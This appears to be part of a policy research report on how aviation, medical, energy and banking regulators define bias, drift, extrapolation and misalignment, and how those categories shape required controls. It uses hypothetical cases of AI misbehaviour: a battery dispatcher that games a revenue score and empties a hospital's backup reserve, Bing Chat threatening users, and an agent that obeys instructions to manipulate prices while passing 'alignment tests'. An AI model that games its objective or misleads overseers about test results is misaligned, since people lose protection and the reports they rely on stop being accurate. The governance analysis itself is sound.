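### Extrapolation

EASA keeps the idea of extrapolation without using the word. It adapted its concept of an operational design domain from SAE J3016, a standard on levels of automation in cars, and requires developers to state the range and distribution of each input. The FDA and the US bank supervisors instead ask mainly what a model is for, which loses part of the research meaning because a model can be used for its intended purpose on inputs far outside the data it was built on.

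EASA's guidance describes an extrapolation problem in a prediction tool without using the word extrapolation, so a researcher searching for that term would miss the passage. EUROCONTROL trained a neural network on three years of flight records to predict how fast aircraft climb. It tested the network on a random 5% of about 370 million samples, held out from training, and the predictions were much closer to the observed climb rates than those of the existing method. But a random sample comes from the same airports and aircraft types as the rest of the data. EASA lists the case of an unknown airport or aircraft type under "robustness" and says that this "remains to be investigated", with the older calculation available as a fallback.

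The related term "drift" also means different things in different sectors. Suppose a company makes two image-recognition tools, one for finding tumours and one for finding cracks in electricity pylons. Each is 90% accurate in development and a steady 80% accurate at its first customer's site, where the images look different. The FDA sometimes uses "data drift" for any difference between development data and data in use, so the hospital's tool could have drift on its first day. Ofgem's glossary defines "model drift" as unforeseen change over time, so the pylon tool has none. Reporting "no drift detected" to both customers would therefore mislead the hospital, even though it would be correct for the pylon operator.

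### Why the meanings changed

The technology alone can't explain these changes. The US Department of Energy and Ofgem wrote about many of the same uses of AI in energy, but the Department used all three research terms while Ofgem relied mostly on fairness and engineering terms.

Existing statutes probably explain most of the differences in how regulators use the term bias. Ofgem has to protect consumers and works alongside equality law, so it connected bias to discrimination. EASA's job is safety, so it set unfair bias aside where nobody was in danger. US bank supervisors could leave unfair bias out of their guidance on models because lending law already covered it.

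A much larger set of documents offers some support for this explanation. For its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify about 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they address. Security, privacy, transparency and robustness were among the best covered. Environmental harm and risks from interactions between AI systems were among the least covered. The researchers suggest that coverage may depend partly on how directly a risk maps to "established regulatory concepts". They did not test that explanation, and most of the documents came from the United States, and many were only proposals. The model also tended to overstate coverage, and the researchers warn that it misinterpreted "governance failure" too badly for that category's high rank to be reliable.

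*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online forum post, reached a similar conclusion from 21 policy instruments, finding that coverage is concentrated on risks that institutions are already equipped to handle. Surprisingly, "alignment and control" had the highest average score of its eight categories. This may be largely because rules on human control are far more common than rules about what goal a system has learned. The post is worth following up, but it is weak evidence on its own.

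Professional habit better explains the wording used for extrapolation. Aircraft engineers were used to flight envelopes, so a declared operating domain was a natural choice. Similarly, bank validators were used to comparing forecasts with outcomes, so their guidance describes statistical bias as a persistent deviation. No statute required either choice of words.

Borrowing explains which terms appear in a regulator's glossary better than it explains how the regulator uses them. Ofgem's glossary combines definitions from an international report on AI safety, Parliament's science office, the data protection regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. These organisations had different purposes, and the rest of Ofgem's guidance does not use the borrowed definition of alignment. EASA drew on equally varied sources, adapting "over-reliance" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary and basing "fairness"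 on EU guidelines against discrimination.

The general frameworks that a sector regulator might start from also contain far more about bias than about misalignment. The EU AI Act does not define bias, but it requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination. Its mention of "alignment with human intent" is in the introductory text, in a recital about general-purpose models. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST divides bias into systemic, computational and statistical, and human-cognitive kinds, but does not list alignment among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

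Who drafts a document matters most for the term "misalignment". The Energy Department worked with a national laboratory, Hall read AI safety research, and the FSB cited two papers on alignment. But one author's use of the word doesn't ensure that others adopt it, and Hall's own committee at the Bank of England later took up his concern without using it.

A word can also change meaning within one organisation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's published language, finds that in 2017 and 2018 the company mostly used "policy" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Later it wrote increasingly about "usage policy" and "policy proposals". The meaning shifted because OpenAI had started to write about different things, not because it had borrowed the word from another profession.

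These explanations overlap because a statute also influences which experts a regulator hires and which frameworks they know. Without drafting records, nobody can measure how much each one contributed.

### The AI Risk Repository as an outside check

Eight cases could easily give a distorted picture, so it helps to compare them with a larger collection. The AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere extracted from published frameworks. It began with 43 frameworks in August 2024, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The current version contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

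Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository* that AI risk frameworks often use similar terms inconsistently, so regulators did not create this inconsistency on their own. Their main analysis covers an intermediate version of the repository with 65 frameworks. They recorded each risk as its source presented it, then revised an existing classification that fitted reasonably well until it could hold all the risks.

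The subdomain closest to misalignment is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. It appeared in 48% of the frameworks, so the idea was not obscure when most sector regulators left the word out. Slattery and colleagues include conflict with ethical standards in this subdomain, much as the FSB does, but they also name reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. A regulator could therefore have widened the term to include ethical conflicts and still covered systems that learn the wrong goals.

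The results for bias are evidence against borrowing from the general literature as the main explanation. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the frameworks, but unequal performance across groups appeared in only 17%. The FDA mostly looks for unequal performance, which would have been easy to miss in that literature. Medicine is a likelier origin, since doctors have long known that a treatment or test may work less well for some patients. But the gap between the percentages may partly reflect how the frameworks were coded, because a framework that mentions only "bias" could fit either subdomain.

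The taxonomy has no separate subdomain for extrapolation or statistical bias. Both would probably come under lack of capability or robustness, which 56% of the frameworks covered. Environmental harm has its own subdomain, in a different part of the taxonomy from system failures, so the Energy Department was unusual in listing energy use beside misalignment. The average framework covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest covered 19. It is therefore normal for a regulator's list to omit a category, and the omission is weak evidence that the regulator neglected the risk.

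### Cooperation and hidden disagreement

Loose vocabulary can help people from different professions examine the same AI system. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) explains, in a discussion of boundary objects, that such a system can be a technical object for an engineer, a legal object for a lawyer and something to manage for an executive. If they had to agree on one meaning first, they might never examine the system. Similarly, a power engineer could use the Energy Department's list without taking a side in a dispute about whether neural networks have goals.

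In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) call a borrowed word a "counterfeit boundary object" when its meaning changes but each side believes the other reads it the same way. With a genuine boundary object, people cooperate knowing that they understand it differently. The paper also distinguishes counterfeits from Peter Galison's "trading zones", in which each community develops its own local meaning for a shared word. According to the paper, a counterfeit carries assumptions from its original field into a field where nobody checks them.

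They illustrate the problem with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft said that long conversations could make the model "confused" and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that this language made it natural to manage the chatbot like a troubled person and harder to think of technical measures, such as an independent filter on its outputs. They concede that they can't show different words would have led to different engineering. Limiting conversation length is also a sensible technical measure, whatever the fault is called, so the example is suggestive at best. Their paper is about psychological words such as "learning" and "trust", but the distinction also applies to the terms compared here.

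EASA mostly keeps the research meaning of "bias", because it defines two meanings in its glossary and tells readers to choose by context. Ofgem is less faithful to it, since it first uses the word to mean discrimination and then, without notice, to mean forecasting error. Only a few lines of text separate the two approaches, which suggests that a regulator can use a word with more than one meaning and still avoid most of the confusion.

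*AI Security Priorities* recommends a more ambitious remedy, a standard taxonomy for the whole field, and ranks it ninth for cost-effectiveness among its proposals. The 74 frameworks in the repository have not produced a common language, and another might not either. Lasser-Chere and colleagues add that new terms can keep the old assumptions. "Maloperation", for example, avoids suggesting that a machine has desires, but it doesn't distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one that performs its task badly.

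*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the boundaries of "AI safety" influence which concerns institutions discuss and which research gets priority. Coldicutt and colleagues note a continuing dispute over whether "safety" refers to present harms to society or to future threats to human existence. Two people who both support "safe AI" can therefore want to spend the same budget on different things.

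A loose term is most dangerous when someone uses it to certify a result. Suppose a developer tells a bank that its trading agent "passed 1,000 alignment tests", each checking whether the agent followed its user's instructions. A supervisor who knows the FSB's definition may assume that the tests covered market manipulation. If 50 of the instructions were to manipulate a price and the agent obeyed them all, the developer would record 50 passes that the supervisor would consider failures.

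## How the choice of categories affects the required controls

How an organisation categorises an AI failure affects which control it adopts, mainly because the category determines who deals with the failure and what evidence they ask for. But the connection is fairly loose, since one control can guard against several kinds of failure and a regulator can only require what the law allows.

### From a label to a safeguard

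Consider again the AI dispatcher that sold a battery's whole reserve on the evening before a storm because its score rewarded only revenue. The utility's managers have to record the incident in their risk register, and each heading leads to a different team:

| Heading | Who deals with it | Evidence they ask for | Likely control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Security team | Records of who used the system | Stricter access |
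| Forecasting error | Forecasters | Predicted and actual outages | A better outage model |
| Misalignment | The team that wrote the score | Tests in which revenue and reserve conflict | A new score or a minimum charge |
| No suitable heading | Nobody in particular | None | Possibly none |

Only the team that wrote the score would repair the dispatcher. The security team could investigate and correctly conclude that nobody had tampered with anything. The forecasters could build a perfect outage model, but using it would not raise the dispatcher's score.

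*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety engineering in much the same order. Engineers identify the sources of risk, evaluate them, choose measures to match, and keep repeating the process after release. The main difficulty at the start is not overlooking anything. Checklists help because people forget things, but they don't protect against risks their writers left out. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their own catalogue is incomplete and also recommend using experienced specialists, who can connect an unfamiliar situation with past incidents.

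In aviation, the evidence a regulator asks for can lead engineers to a particular technique. EASA's concept paper calls for evidence that a model meets its requirements and stays stable across its whole operational design domain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that ordinary testing can't fully provide this, because no finite set of tests covers a very large range of inputs. If a dispatcher had 20 inputs and each could take ten values, a computer that tested a million combinations a second would need about three million years to test all 10²⁰. Researchers have therefore turned to formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a network obeys a stated rule for every input in a range. They would have had much less reason to do so if the regulator had asked only for average accuracy. They used one verification tool, Reluplex, to prove ten properties of early neural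 networks for a collision-avoidance system.

### One battery under several frameworks

Suppose the utility copied each body's approach in turn. This is only an illustration, because most of these bodies do not regulate batteries and their officials might apply the documents differently.

| Approach | Control | Would it catch the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | Human supervision | Probably, if the operator knows about the storm |
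| Ofgem, on fairness | Fairness review | Only if the power cut harms one group more than others |
| Ofgem, on safety | Check that outcomes are as required | Yes, if the hospital's supply is a required outcome |
| EASA | Operating limits with a fallback | Yes, if the forecast wind exceeds a declared limit |
| FDA, on medical devices | Subgroup tests and monitoring | Probably not |
| US bank supervisors | Independent validation | Perhaps, if the validator questions the target |
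| Financial stability authorities | Market surveillance | No |

Human supervision depends on what the operator sees. If she has to approve only sales above 10 megawatt-hours, the dispatcher could sell the whole reserve in 5-megawatt-hour lots without her approval.

The dispatcher would probably pass a fairness review. The hospital and the waterworks serve the whole district, so a reviewer who compared customers by age or income might find that every group had suffered about equally. A reviewer who treated hospital patients as a group would notice the problem, but a revenue score gives reviewers no reason to make that comparison.

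Under EASA's approach, a simpler system would take over once the forecast wind passed the limit, and it could follow a fixed rule to keep the reserve. The hospital would have power even if nobody had realised that the score was wrong, but the fault would remain. If six of the utility's last ten long power cuts followed storms beyond the limit, the fallback would have protected the hospital in those six. In the other four, perhaps after a transformer failed on a mild evening, the battery could still have been empty. A written requirement to keep a reserve at all times would cover those cases too, and EASA expects developers to verify that a system meets every requirement.

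The FDA's subgroup tests would show high revenue in every season and at every site. Monitoring might flag the unfamiliar wind speeds, but perhaps only after the dispatcher had sold the reserve. The agency's draft guidance more usefully recommends that the reference standard reflect the clinical task. A reviewer who applied this recommendation to the battery would object that revenue is a poor measure of whether a hospital can stay open.

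A bank validator who compared predicted revenue with actual revenue would also find nothing wrong. She could still reject the model as conceptually unsound if the utility had documented that the battery's purpose was backup power. But the US agencies' 2026 guidance might not apply, because it excludes agentic AI and a dispatcher that trades by itself could count as an agent.

Market surveillance is the least suitable control. Selling electricity when prices are high adds supply when buyers most need it, so the sale would look proper. A dispatcher that kept its reserve might attract more suspicion, since holding back supply is one way to push prices up.

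Apart from the human operator and the wind limit, the checks most likely to succeed depend on a written requirement that the hospital keep its power. Given that requirement, the utility could catch the fault as a safety failure, a poor reference standard or an unsound model. If nobody had written it down, even a category called "misalignment" might not help much, because testers could judge the dispatcher only by the revenue score.

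### Whether legal powers explain both

A regulator's legal powers may shape both its categories and its controls. Ofgem can fine companies that treat consumers unfairly, which may explain why it has a fairness category and recommends checks for discrimination. EASA's terms of reference for its rules on AI trustworthiness likewise start from the EU AI Act, as the first objective shows. If legal powers fully explain the controls, renaming a category would not change them. Testing this properly would require a regulator to change its categories but not its powers.

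The US Department of Energy and Ofgem sort AI risks differently, but comparing them is a poor test of how categories affect controls because they also have different powers and work in different countries. Their controls still overlap, since both recommend human oversight. Stewart and colleagues recommend a control for extrapolation without treating it as a category of risk. Their white paper for the department groups risks under headings such as cybersecurity, operations, regulation, supply chain and privacy. In a separate passage on preparing data, they suggest flagging inputs outside the range seen in training as a warning that the model may be extrapolating. A utility could therefore adopt the right safeguard as good data engineering, though someone would still have to be responsible for responding to the warning.

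EASA is a better comparison because it widened its guidance without gaining an obvious new power. Its 2024 concept paper did not cover reinforcement learning, but the proposed issue of June 2026 does. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the new issue calls for evidence about training scenarios and stored knowledge as well as data. The AI Act, which came into force between the two issues, probably doesn't explain the change, because EASA describes the new issue as completing the technical scope of a roadmap it published in May 2023.

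This supports the idea that categories affect the evidence a regulator asks for, although admitting a whole learning technique is a much bigger change than renaming a risk. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a regulator can hardly include a technique before anyone knows what evidence to request. Researchers had already begun working that out. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe, and demonstrates the result on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything.

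Bank supervision shows most clearly how the choice of category affects the evidence that regulators recommend. Suppose a US bank uses a neural network to estimate the chance of default and a language model to write credit assessments. The same supervisors have the same powers over both, but the 2026 guidance recommends validation and outcomes analysis only for the neural network.

The choice of category makes less difference to enforcement. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will criticise a bank only if its weak risk management is linked to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law, and either model could lead to one of these. The exclusion of generative and agentic AI may also be temporary, because the OCC has said the agencies' planned request for information will cover them.

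British expectations can cover language models, and Singapore's guidelines explicitly cover generative AI. A bank operating in Britain, Singapore and the United States may therefore validate a tool in London that its New York office handles under general risk management. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. These differences matter to banks, but they are limited evidence that the choice of categories causes the differences in controls, because the three countries' supervisors also have different powers.

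The required controls also depend on the likely harm, whatever the category. In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if people rely on that output for safety without such a check. Stewart and colleagues similarly advise matching controls to consequences.

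On this evidence, categories mostly influence the kind of evidence regulators request. Legal powers determine whether regulators can require it, and the possible harm affects how much is enough. No comparison here separates these three factors well enough to measure how much each contributes.

### What the mapping studies found

Larger studies can show whether documents that mention a risk also describe a control for it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, it counted the documents that mentioned the risk and calculated the share of them with "good coverage", which requires clear procedures or governance measures and usually takes at least a paragraph.

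| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 27% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 9 | 11% |

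Misalignment, which the study lists as AI pursuing its own goals, appears in only 38 documents. Ten of those (26%) cover it well, about the same proportion as for robustness, so most of the gap between the two risks comes from how many documents mention each one. The proportion is unstable with so few documents. If three more of the 38 had covered misalignment well, it would have been 34%.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks which fit established regulatory categories, such as privacy and security, are more likely to receive operational detail. The totals are consistent with this, as 73 documents cover security well and only 10 cover misalignment well. But among documents that mention a given risk, security is covered slightly worse than misalignment, and privacy about as well. Discrimination is covered much better, perhaps because lawmakers can borrow from decades of civil rights law.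 This favours the explanation based on legal powers, though security also has many existing rules.

The study also compared the documents with the judgement of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. For one sector and one risk, the basic measure is:

divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

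Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud (a rating of 5), but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. A rating of 5 counts as 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A rating of 3 counts as 0.5, so a sector with that rating that appeared in half the documents would have a divergence of zero. Finance has the largest overall divergence of the 14 sectors, and health care's is also high once the measure accounts for how much detail the documents contain.

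These scores rank sectors by attention and do not measure gaps in protection. The archive behind the study mostly leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, and finance and health care have many such laws. A bank's AI system may therefore be subject to strict controls that the figures leave out. The study also gives a proposed bill the same weight as a law in force.

A language model classified the documents, which adds some uncertainty. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that maintains the archive, reports that researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has found that the model tends to overstate coverage, so some of the documents counted as mentioning misalignment may barely deal with it.

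The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* used a stricter scale, on which a policy scores 1 for mentioning a risk, 2 for including some measures against it and 3 for adding enforcement. The average score across 29 types of risk was 0.64, which is consistent with Hung and colleagues' finding that naming a risk rarely leads to detailed controls.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations, meaning actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful, from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. People made the final decisions about what to extract because the language models tried for this task sometimes invented, merged or missed items. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 mitigations (15%), data governance for 57 (7%) and monitoring after deployment for 50 (6%). Only 9 (1%) were technical methods for aligning a model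 with human intentions.

That last figure is striking because most of the frameworks concern the most advanced AI systems, where misalignment is a prominent worry. General safeguards such as testing, monitoring and staged release can also reveal a system that pursues the wrong goal, so the figure doesn't show that misalignment has almost no controls. A category may lead an organisation to these safeguards instead of one made for the purpose. The figure also gives more weight to a framework that splits one safeguard into ten items than to one that lists it once.

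Saeri and colleagues also tried grouping the mitigations by the risk they address, but found that more of them fit a structure based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure applied to technology or people. Seven of the 13 frameworks explicitly linked mitigations to risks, two did so implicitly and four not at all. One framework, for instance, pairs a system for validating alignment with the risk that an AI pursues its own goals. Without such links, a manager who has identified a risk must work out which control to use. The researchers consider adding these links a critical next step.

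### Shared or separate definitions

The main argument for shared definitions is that organisations can reuse links between risks and controls more easily if they mean the same thing by their terms. Saeri and colleagues support this argument and quote the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, which declared in 2022 that "shared terminologies and taxonomies are essential" for managing AI risk across borders. They found that the names of controls can be ambiguous too. For example, "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can refer to many different methods, and there is little agreement on who should do it.

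Shared definitions would also help people learn from failures in other sectors. Suppose energy, health, aviation and finance each record five cases of specification gaming a year, under the headings "maloperation", "wrong reference standard", "unmet requirement" and "model error" respectively. People in each sector would see a few odd incidents and not realize that there were 20 cases of the same problem.

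The argument for sector-specific definitions is that the same number can mean very different things in different sectors. Stewart and colleagues note that US grid frequency normally stays between about 59.8 and 60.2 hertz, so an AI system has to recognise a drop of 0.2 hertz as a major event. A general rule for spotting unusual data could easily treat this 0.3% change as noise. Stewart and colleagues also argue that using AI well on the grid requires people who understand both the models and the power system. The OCC notes that even within banking, practices that suit one bank may not suit another that has different risks or uses its model differently.

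EASA takes a position between the two. It recommends that Asian and Pacific aviation authorities develop common questions, terminology and expectations about evidence, but does not ask them to adopt a single regulatory model. Agreeing on these is easier within aviation, where the same aircraft fly between countries and engineers already share many concepts, than between hospitals and power companies, which have less in common.

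Software can also translate between separate vocabularies. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) presents IBM's taxonomy of AI risks and tools for linking it to others, including those from MIT and NIST. Organisations can add their own definitions and contribute the links they make. This avoids a long negotiation over a universal vocabulary, but an incorrect link could lead to the wrong control. If a utility treated Ofgem's main sense of "bias" as equivalent to EASA's "bias in the model", it might order a fairness review for a wind forecast that was simply too high.

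Gipiškis and colleagues offer a more promising way to divide the work. Their catalogue describes each risk and measure but leaves out when to use the measures, so that standards writers working under different laws can copy the text. Regulators could share a description of specification gaming and still set their own tests and limits. They would need to set their own because the acceptable level of risk is partly a moral question. Engineers in long-established fields can often look up an approved threshold in a standard, but Gipiškis and colleagues see no such option for the newest general-purpose AI.
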